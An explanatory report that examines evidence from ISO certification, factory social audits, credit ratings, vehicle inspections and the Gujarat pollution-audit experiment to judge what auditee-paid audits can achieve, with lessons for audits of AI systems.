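# What the Track Record of Certification and Social Audits Predicts for AI Audits

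## How certification, social audits and AI audits work

In certification, an independent organisation examines a company and gives written assurance that it meets a published set of requirements. Companies have bought certificates for decades to show customers and governments that they manage product quality, pollution or staff safety. Clothing brands and retailers rely on a similar service called a social audit, in which an inspector, usually from a commercial firm, checks a workplace against a labour and safety code. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to buy certificates and audits too, and some laws now require them.

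A certificate records that an organisation passed an audit. The people who rely on it mostly care about things the auditor may never have measured, such as how many workers get hurt, how much waste reaches the river, or whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. The older kinds of audit have left a lot of evidence on whether organisations that pass do less harm. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, 676,232 for environmental management and 542,527 for health and safety at work.

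### Who checks whom, and who pays

*Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) defines an audit as a check, made with some level of confidence, that its target meets a set of rules or expectations. The definition builds on Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society*. A third-party audit is one by an organisation that is neither the audited party nor its customer, whoever pays for it. Faveri and Auld stress that an auditor compares practice with a particular standard rather than searching for problems of any kind. The auditor can therefore pass over whatever the standard leaves out. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people, an auditing firm had checked the site against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structural soundness.

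Certification starts with the organization that writes the standard. For ISO 9001 and related standards, this is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, whose members are national standards bodies. ISO does not issue certificates or allow anyone to use its logo in connection with them. According to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*, its income in 2024 was 49.9 million Swiss francs. Membership fees brought in 22.6 million, royalties on standards sold by members 14.9 million, and ISO's own net sales 7.0 million. The rest was funding for particular activities. ISO therefore gains when more companies buy a standard, but its accounts list no fees for certificates.

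A certification body, which is a company that audits organisations against the standard, issues the certificate. The client chooses the certification body, asks it for a quotation and pays it. This is the auditee-pays arrangement. ISO advises clients to compare several certification bodies before choosing one.

Accreditation bodies check whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, accredits the inspection company Bureau Veritas to certify AI management systems, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). Certification bodies also pay for their own assessment. *Accreditation costs*, a price guide from the British accreditation body UKAS, estimates about £24,450 a year for a certification body with a head office and two offices abroad. This covers, among other things, a UKAS assessor watching three audits a year. A small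 certification body pays about £10,219 and normally has one audit watched. Three audits are a small sample for a firm with hundreds of clients, though the assessor watches each one in full.

In Britain, the government recognises only one accreditor, UKAS, so a certification body cannot easily shop around for a more lenient one. But it can operate without accreditation. ISO recommends that certification bodies follow the international rules for certification, and lets them decide whether to seek accreditation.

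At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Since 1 January 2026 they have done so through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Clients pay certification bodies, which in turn pay accreditation bodies. The customers, workers and neighbours who rely on the certificate neither choose nor pay any of these bodies.

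### An ISO audit, step by step

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), which sells certification, describes the usual sequence. The client applies and states what the certificate should cover, and NSAI then works out how long the audit will take. For an AI certificate, it starts from the number of employees who work on AI and adjusts the time by percentages for factors such as sensitive uses, complex systems and reliance on outside suppliers.

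In the first stage, auditors mostly review the client's documents, the scope it has set and the design of its procedures, and point out gaps. Sigman (2025), who works for Schellman, which carries out such audits, writes in *ISO 42001* that this typically takes one or two days. The main audit follows and lasts about one to three weeks. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that people do what the documents describe. Where practice falls short of a requirement, they record a nonconformity, which the client has to address before it gets the certificate.

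The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditors return for a surveillance audit, a shorter review in which they test only a sample of the organisation's controls. A full audit then starts the cycle again. Between visits, the standard requires the organisation to carry out internal audits and management reviews.

### A factory social audit

*Beyond social auditing*, by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists three ways a multinational company can have its suppliers inspected: send its own staff, hire private auditors, or require the supplier to obtain a certificate. The supplier usually pays for the certificate. One well-known certificate is SA8000, which Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit, created in 1997. Firms that audit for SA8000 need a licence from SAI and pay it an annual commission, so SAI, unlike ISO, earns income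 from the firms whose work it supervises.

Some audits take place on an agreed date, and others are supposed to be a surprise. Type Investigations, an American investigative newsroom, followed the career of Kishore Sharfudeen, an Indian factory manager who became an SA8000 auditor for the Italian firm RINA. SA8000's follow-up visits, which then took place every six months, were officially unannounced, but Sharfudeen and a colleague said that consultants working for the factories often settled the dates with the auditors.

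On the day of the audit, the auditor works through a long checklist. In the morning the auditor tours the site, where blocked exits and missing fire extinguishers should be visible. In the afternoon the auditor reads wage slips and attendance, overtime and fire-training records, then interviews workers. The auditor uses the interviews to check the records on pay and hours, and to find problems that leave no paper trail, such as sexual harassment or pressure on union members. The audit usually produces a corrective action plan, which lists the violations with a deadline for each. Workers have no right to see the auditor's findings. The auditor may check the corrections on a later visit, or accept photographs and documents as proof.

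Auditors have a lot to cover in a day. As in an ISO audit, the number of workers determines how much time they must spend. Sharfudeen and his colleague said that RINA undercounted workers to keep visits short. SAI investigated Sharfudeen's complaints about RINA's audits and cleared the firm of wrongdoing in 2011.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 extends this system to AI. ISO published it in December 2023 with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Like ISO 9001, it is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages something, not for the results it achieves. ISO (2023) sums up the method as "Plan-Do-Check-Act": set policies and goals, carry them out, measure, and correct.

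ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, leaves most of the choices to the organisation. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable and assesses its risks against them, including consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It must also carry out a separate assessment of how the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its systems could affect people.

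Next the organisation picks its controls, the measures meant to change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in an annex. Sigman counts 38 controls on that list, under nine objectives. The headings in the ISO/IEC (2023) final draft include verification and validation of systems, quality of data, event logs and communication of incidents. The organisation may leave out controls if it writes down why, and one permitted reason is that its own risk assessment found them unnecessary. Managers then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

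An auditor can therefore fail a company that has no procedure for validating its models, or that has one and ignores it. But the auditor does not have to run a model, and the standard sets no maximum error rate and does not list dangerous abilities that a model must lack. Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door readers, obtained the certificate in July 2026. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices. Buyers need a different test to find out how often a reader opens the door to the wrong person.

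There is still a decent argument for certifying the management. A test covers one model on one day, while developers keep changing their systems, and some systems keep learning in use. A company with a routine for testing, logging and repair may catch faults that arise after the audit. That depends on the routine working, and the standard itself includes the caution that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

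Certifying an AI product is separate from certifying how a company manages AI and has its own rules, although a company can use its management certificate as one input to product certification. ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management, covering auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and audit time. It was published nineteen months after the standard those bodies audit against.

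### Four activities called AI audits

People use the term "AI audit" for at least four activities, and certification is only one of them. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society group, reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts with her team. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argues that the vocabulary was loose enough that lawmakers could require an "audit" and get a checkbox exercise.

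| Activity | What the assessor examines | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certification | Policies, records and staff practice, against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | How the models behave |
| Bias audit of a deployed tool | The tool's results for different groups of people, on a fixed measure | Any harm outside that measure |
| Evaluation of a model | The model's abilities and behaviour under test | How it behaves inside a product, and what the developer does about the findings |
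| Examination of a whole developer | Models, safeguards, security and internal decisions together | Whatever the developer keeps from the assessor |

The standard example of a bias audit is the one required by New York City's Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Bogen considers such a narrow audit good for comparing companies but poor at finding forms of discrimination that nobody defined beforehand.

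Evaluations of models vary more. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, sometimes with no set list of what to look for. Open-ended red-teaming is not an audit under Faveri and Auld's definition, because the testers have no standard to check against. This is a drawback, since nobody can fail without a standard. But testers who have a standard may look only for what it covers. This seems the more worrying problem, because people are still discovering AI's hazards.

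The broadest activity is examining a frontier AI developer, a company that builds general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. This can range from reading the company's own summary to working inside the company, and researchers have proposed graded levels of assurance to distinguish these depths of examination. More independent examiners tend to have less access. Outsiders with no contract are free to criticise the company, but they may be unable to check even whether the data it provides is accurate.

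### What counts as evidence that an audit worked

Suppose certified factories have half as many injuries as uncertified ones. They may have been safer before they were certified, which is a selection effect, or the audit may have made them safer, which is a treatment effect. Before Sharfudeen became an auditor, he looked after the staff of a sock factory and took pride in its safe workrooms and decent hostel. When the factory applied for SA8000 certification in 2006, the auditors told him that everything looked perfect. Any difference between its conditions and those of uncertified factories already existed, so it was a selection effect. If the auditors had found a locked fire exit, and the factory had opened it to get the certificate, that change would have been a treatment effect.

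A brand choosing between suppliers can benefit from a selection effect alone, since it only wants to find the better factory. But a government considering compulsory certification needs a treatment effect, because compulsion brings in all the factories that would otherwise have stayed away.

An organisation can also adopt a policy or certificate on paper while its daily practice stays the same, which researchers call decoupling. In his later job, for example, Sharfudeen read records of eight-hour days at factories where he understood twelve hours to be normal.

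An audit can fail in three ways. The auditor may not find the truth, the auditor may find it but not report it, or the audited party may not change in response. Sharfudeen said he saw many hazards on his factory tours but only a fraction of them reached the reports to SAI. That is a failure of reporting, so better training would not have fixed it. Bogen describes the third kind of failure in AI, where an assessment finds a problem and the people responsible find it interesting but carry on as before. Having the auditee pay most directly affects the first two, because an auditor who hopes for the client's next contract has a reason to look less hard and report less.

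## What theory predicts when the audited party pays

### The auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor has found something bad and is deciding whether to shade the report, which means making the client look better than the evidence warrants. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping this client, and p the added chance of losing the client after a bad report. Let d be the chance that someone catches the auditor shading, and F the penalty that follows. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report when

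pV > dF

For example, if V is $10,000, p is 0.5 and F is $100,000, an honest bad report costs the auditor $5,000 on average. Shading the report costs $2,000 on average if d is 0.02 and $20,000 if d is 0.2, so the auditor gains by shading only in the first case. The costs of honesty and shading are equal when d is 0.05. If d stays at 0.02, raising the penalty to $250,000 would also make them equal, but a small audit firm may not have $250,000 to lose.

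A regulator can also reduce the left-hand side by assigning the auditor and preventing the client from dismissing it. Then p is close to zero, and even a 2% risk of the penalty is enough to favour honesty. The client could still offer a bribe, which would add to the left-hand side.

V can be much larger than the audit fee. New York State has private stations test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most stations also do repairs, which can bring in over $2,000 a year per car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that car owners were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year if their car failed. *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring* (Pierce and Toffel, 2013) found that a station's strictness depended partly on what else it sold and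 how its owners supervised it.

The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate. In 2010 New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together affecting about 1.5% of the stations. If three-quarters of the stations were cheating, each cheating station had about a 2% chance of being caught that year. If only a tenth were cheating, the chance was about 15%.

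The people who rely on the report could pay for it instead. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, once charged investors for their ratings. They switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings for free.

### Reputation and its limits

Defenders of the auditee-pays arrangement reply that an auditor's reports are worth buying only if people believe them. Thomas McGuire, then an executive at the rating agency Moody's, said in 1995 that the agency's track record was "our bread and butter". An audit firm with 1,000 clients like the one above stands to lose $10 million if people stop believing it. Even a 2% chance of exposure then costs the firm $200,000 on average, forty times what it gains by shading one report.

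Reputation disciplines an auditor only if the harm surfaces while the auditor still cares about its reputation, people blame the auditor for it, and clients then leave. Each of these conditions can fail. A factory may operate for years with a locked fire exit before it has a fire, and credit rating agencies rate many corporate bonds ten or twenty years before the bonds fall due.

A good name is also worth less when competition reduces future profits. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this using Fitch's growth as a competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch grew most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. When competition from Fitch was low, companies that Standard &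 Poor's had rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had rated as safe. When competition was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might explain the change. But its growth did not follow industry profits or demand for debt. And companies' accounts predicted default as well as before, which suggests that rating them had not become harder. Becker and Milbourn also cite studies in which competition improved the ratings of insurers and the forecasts of share analysts. Investors indirectly pay the share analysts, and soon find out whether a forecast was right. So competition may do most damage where the audited party pays and mistakes take years to show.

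More direct evidence on payment comes from companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake (Strobl and Xia, 2012, *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation*).

Reputation also fails if buyers only want the certificate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost. An auditor known for careful measuring has little to offer such a client. Investors do not always want accurate credit ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that accurate ratings have "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades.

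Carbon offsets have several of these problems at once. A carbon credit stands for a ton of emissions that a project has removed or avoided, and a company can buy it instead of cutting its own emissions. The project's developer chooses and pays the auditor. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*, looked at 95 projects that had sold far more credits than they deserved. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. Of the 33 auditors Verra approved at the end of 2024, 21 had worked on at least one of these projects. One auditor accepted a fire risk of zero for a forest after seeing unattended fires there. Giles and Coglianese argue that a strict auditor would struggle to stay in business, because developers want more credits and nearly all registries earn money by issuing them.

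Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that Coglianese and Giles chose, from 2,485 projects, ones they already knew were bad, and that four auditors handled most of the problem validations. Verra also says it suspended four auditors over rice-growing projects. In a reply published in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Coglianese and Giles say they only wanted to see whether the failures came from a few firms.

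They did show that the failures were spread widely, but not how often auditors fail. A firm that has audited hundreds of projects could appear on the list once even if it is usually strict. The study also had no comparison group of projects whose auditors were paid another way, so it cannot show that payment caused the failures. It is better evidence about reputation, because the auditors in the count were still active in December 2024 (Transparency International U.S., *Auditing Carbon Offsets*, 2025). Blame is also easy to pass on. Verra attributed some of the bad credits to alleged fraud by a developer, and the auditors' trade association said that the "program operator", meaning a registry such as Verra, was responsible for the integrity of credits.

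### When auditors compete for clients

The inequality treats p as a fixed number, but a client is more likely to leave a strict auditor if there is a lenient one nearby. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) models this for vehicle inspections. Two stations charge the same price, and drivers know which is lenient. The cost of cheating is the chance of getting caught times the penalty, as above.

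Suppose two stations share 300 drivers and earn $30 per test, and that being lenient costs $8 per test in expected penalties. If only one station is lenient, it attracts 200 of the drivers. The other 100 prefer the shorter queue at the honest one. With these illustrative numbers, a station earns:

| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| Station is lenient | $4,400 | $3,300 |

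Both stations do best if both are honest. But a station that thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or lenient expects $3,750 from honesty and $3,850 from leniency, so it cheats. A single owner of both stations would have no rival and would be honest.

Chile's government decides how many inspection firms each area has, which let Barahona and colleagues follow the same firms and vehicles as competitors arrived. They used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new competitor entered, the pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations turned away only half as many polluting cars. Air pollution at nearby monitors increased by about 20%, which suggests that the cars had not become cleaner. Road accidents did not change, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to repair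 bad brakes.

The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This may explain why Bennett and colleagues found a much smaller effect in New York, where many stations already had rivals close by. Across 28 million tests, one more station within 0.2 miles meant that about one extra car passed out of every 100 that should have failed. The effect is small, but it looks like cheating, because stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not respond to nearby rivals. It also appeared in older cars, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and hardly at all in newer ones. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, a separate study of emissions tests by Pierce and Snyder, found that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

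If certification works the same way, adding a certification body to a crowded market will make little difference, but assigning each client a single body that it cannot replace could make a large difference.

### Bias without dishonesty

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman and two colleagues, 1997) argues that the problem starts earlier, because people with a stake in a conclusion accept evidence for it too easily and look for flaws in evidence against it, without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual version of this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

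*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments that linked participants to one side of a dispute. The link biased what they said in public. It also biased their private judgments, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said.

An auditor who sincerely believes a flattering report is not weighing pV against dF, so a larger F may do little. Martin reports that Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in a 2002 article for removing the incentive itself instead of relying on penalties, and that they thought telling investors about a conflict of interest could even make auditors more biased.

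Bias needs some room for judgment, though apparently not much. Carbon auditors have plenty, far more than a factory auditor deciding whether a door is locked. Giles says in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that she counted over 100 judgments in a single audit. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) explains that auditors must judge, among other things, whether a project would have gone ahead without the money from credits, which nobody can measure directly.

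The experiments show that the bias exists, but not how much of the error in real audits it explains. It cannot explain all of that error, because some mechanics knowingly test a clean car in place of a dirty one.

Familiarity may add to the problem. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) expect auditors who return to a factory to look again at what they noticed last time and to come to share the managers' point of view. That could happen no matter who pays, so assigning auditors would not prevent it if the same auditor kept returning.

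### Certificates as signals, and decoupling

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a costly credential can reveal quality if it costs good candidates less than bad ones. Suppose a safety certificate brings a factory $50,000 in extra orders. A safe factory can meet the requirements for $20,000, while a dangerous one would have to spend $80,000. Only the safe factory will apply, so selection alone lets buyers trust the certificate.

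Now suppose a lenient auditor lets the dangerous factory through for $30,000. Both factories will get the certificate, and buyers will learn nothing from it. This hurts the safe factory, so good companies have some reason to want strict auditors. But each would also like its own audit to be cheap and easy.

An organisation can decouple its formal procedures from its actual work even when its auditor is honest. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following such a procedure closely may interfere with the work, so the organisation keeps the two separate and avoids looking too closely at what staff do. An auditor who checks only that the procedure exists can truthfully report that it does.

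Michael Power took this further in *The Audit Society*. When an activity is hard to inspect, auditors tend to inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, which gives the organisation a reason to produce records they can check. Power saw that these records may have little to do with the real work, or that staff may start to organise the work around them. A management-system standard seems especially open to both problems, because the auditor is there to examine the system.

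### Predictions

These theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what the evidence should show.

- If auditors shade reports to keep clients, the same auditor should report more problems when someone else assigns and pays it. An experiment in Gujarat tested this.
- Deliberately false readings should bunch just inside the legal limit, since the client only needs to pass and a small lie is harder to spot.
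- Repeat measurements and penalties should be enough to stop deliberate shading. They should do less against unconscious bias, where cutting the auditor's tie to the client should matter more.
- If certificates are only signals, certified organisations should already be better before certification and should not pull further ahead afterwards.
- Under decoupling, conditions should improve most where auditors look, such as paperwork and fire extinguishers, and least where a short visit reveals little, such as harassment or true working hours. Surprise visits should also turn up more violations than announced ones.
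- Accurate reports should reduce harm only where someone who reads them can make it more expensive to ignore a problem than to fix it.

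## Randomised experiments on audits and inspections

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign factories to get the treatment or not. The two groups should start out alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the treatment rather than to selection. The most informative experiment on auditing is the Gujarat pollution study, which ran in 2009 and 2010.

### The safeguards that failed

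Gujarat has required third-party pollution audits since 1996. The High Court ordered them after farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations, helped fund this experiment. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

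The court foresaw conflicts of interest, and the rules that Duflo and colleagues describe look strict even now. Each four-person audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If the regulator found an auditor's reports inaccurate, it could withdraw the auditor's licence and void the auditor's reports on other plants.

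In the earlier inequality, F was large but d was tiny. The regulator believed the reports were unreliable, so it barely reviewed them, and an auditor who made up a reading had little to fear. Rotating auditors did not help much, because the plant also chose the next one. Factory owners asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but the court refused.

Prices also suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Proper sampling and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants in the control group paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, and a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Reputation still had a little value, since Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more.

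### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put half the plants in each region into the treatment group. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 treatment plants, four things changed:

- The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
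- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges carried out backchecks on a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

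Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

| Share of readings, all pollutants | Control: backcheck | Control: auditor | Treatment: backcheck | Treatment: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
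| Within the legal limit | 56% | 85% | 62% | 67% |
| Only just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 10% | 37% | 9% | 18% |

At the control plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut that share to about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%.

The false readings clustered just inside the limit, as they would if auditors deliberately shaded their reports. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, auditors placed 73% of control plants just inside the limit, while the colleges' backchecks placed only 19% there. If plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law demands, or the state had set its limits at levels that plants were already meeting, the backchecks would have clustered there too.

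The auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to hide an excellent reading, so some auditors had probably measured nothing and written down a number that would pass.

Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, whereas the backchecks were a surprise. A plant could run its filters for the auditor and switch them off afterwards, so some of the 29% may have been accurate readings from an unusually clean day. Advance notice cannot easily explain why the treatment worked, though. Treatment plants had more reason to clean up temporarily for the auditor, which would have made their auditors' reports look less accurate. A trial in hospitals has tested advance notice separately.

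Some audit firms worked in both groups (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself to test whether the better terms had simply attracted better auditors. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at its treatment plants than at its control plants. Real differences in pollution do not explain this, because the treatment plants were, if anything, cleaner. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the backchecks, the difference was in the same direction but less certain, with about a 12% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. The firms evidently knew how to report a violation, so more training would have done little to improve their reports on the control plants.

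The researchers tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. They doubted that the parts would work alone. A plant can bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, which could outweigh the threat of backchecks. And even with assigned auditors, the old market price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

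Reported pollution at treatment plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when auditors could begin earning a bonus for accuracy. Reports on control plants showed no such jump. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. But it suggests that a year of assigned clients, fixed fees and backchecks had not removed all the error, and that paying auditors for accuracy reduced it further.

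### Which plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The drop in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

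A few very dirty control plants also account for much of the average fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and other samples from the same plants were also far above average. Either way, the experiment provides much stronger evidence about how the reports changed than about how much pollution fell.

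The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, and this increase could be due to chance. Plants far above the limit moved closer to it, while those slightly above it mostly stayed where they were.

How the regulator used penalties probably explains this. It was willing to punish, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten at least once. But it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little worse than a letter or a citation if its auditor reported honestly. For the dirtiest plants, the penalties after an honest report had come to cost more than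 cleaning up.

This is an inference from the pattern, since the experiment did not vary the penalties, but it fits the prediction that accurate reports reduce harm only where someone can impose consequences for ignoring them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. A regulator that never punished anyone would have had most of the same costs and perhaps none of the benefits.

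### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved a permanent version in 2012, with random assignment, set fees and rechecking by academic auditors, but without the accuracy bonus. A court had created the audits, so a court also had to approve the changes. 3ie dates the reform to 23 January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. Random assignment was still in use when Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) reproduced the regulator's instructions for the coming year.

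The backchecks did not last as well. In 2019 the regulator's staff were still reading the audit reports, but nobody was returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable".

Gujarat therefore adopted a version of the reform that nobody had tested. If the reform's parts depend on one another, as Duflo and colleagues argued, much of the gain could disappear without the backchecks, because a desk review is unlikely to catch a false number that looks plausible.

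Later evidence on the quality of the audits is thin and rather discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, reviews audit reports on 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries, for 2017 to 2019. It says that the air readings in those reports did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from continuous monitors. The mismatches do not prove dishonesty, because emissions vary from day to day and the chapter does not give the size or direction of the differences. But the regulator also missed errors it could have found without visiting a site. Only six of the 26 reports calculated total emissions of pollutants, and five of those got the total wrong because they mixed units.

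The regulator has also become more stretched. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it took each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so annual samples per permit fell from about two to less than one. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. Plants may therefore have less to fear from an honest audit report now than they did during the experiment.

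Two other states that admired the reform, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on their own versions but made no changes. Neither had a system of third-party auditors to reform, and national rules required plants only to certify their own compliance.

The national government has since taken up part of the idea. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules. One rule says auditors will be matched to projects at random, but another lets owners assign audits themselves. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and that the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation.

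The scheme has been slow to start. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry put the council, a government body, in charge in March 2026. In late May the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### When the government inspects

Gujarat's reform improved the information reaching a regulator, while a study in California measured the effects of inspections by the regulator itself. The state's safety agency had been randomly selecting some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

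Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so managers discouraging claims after an inspection could explain some of the fall. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, because costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, and serious injuries, which make up much of the cost, are the hardest to hide.

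These inspectors worked for the state and could fine employers. The study does not separate the effect of fearing a fine from the effect of a trained outsider pointing out hazards, such as a missing guard on a machine. A competent private auditor might achieve something similar if the benefit came mainly from the advice, but one with no power over the employer would achieve less if it came mainly from the threat of fines.

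### When buyers enforce the law

Laura Boudreau, an economist, tested enforcement by private companies in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladesh requires factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but the government did little to enforce this. Boudreau worked with a group formed after the Rana Plaza collapse by 29 multinational clothing companies and retailers that bought from these factories. The group enforced the committee requirement at a randomly chosen half of 84 suppliers and left the rest as a comparison.

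Factories complied more with the law when their customers insisted on it. Safety also improved, but only slightly. Only factories that were already better managed made these gains, and workers at poorly managed factories became less satisfied with their jobs.

Of these trials, Boudreau's is the closest to a test of a management-system standard, because the buyers enforced a process rather than a result. Enforcing the process did make some workplaces safer, which is mildly encouraging. But it helped least in the factories with the weakest management, which are presumably the ones a compulsory standard would most need to change.

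### Applying the results elsewhere

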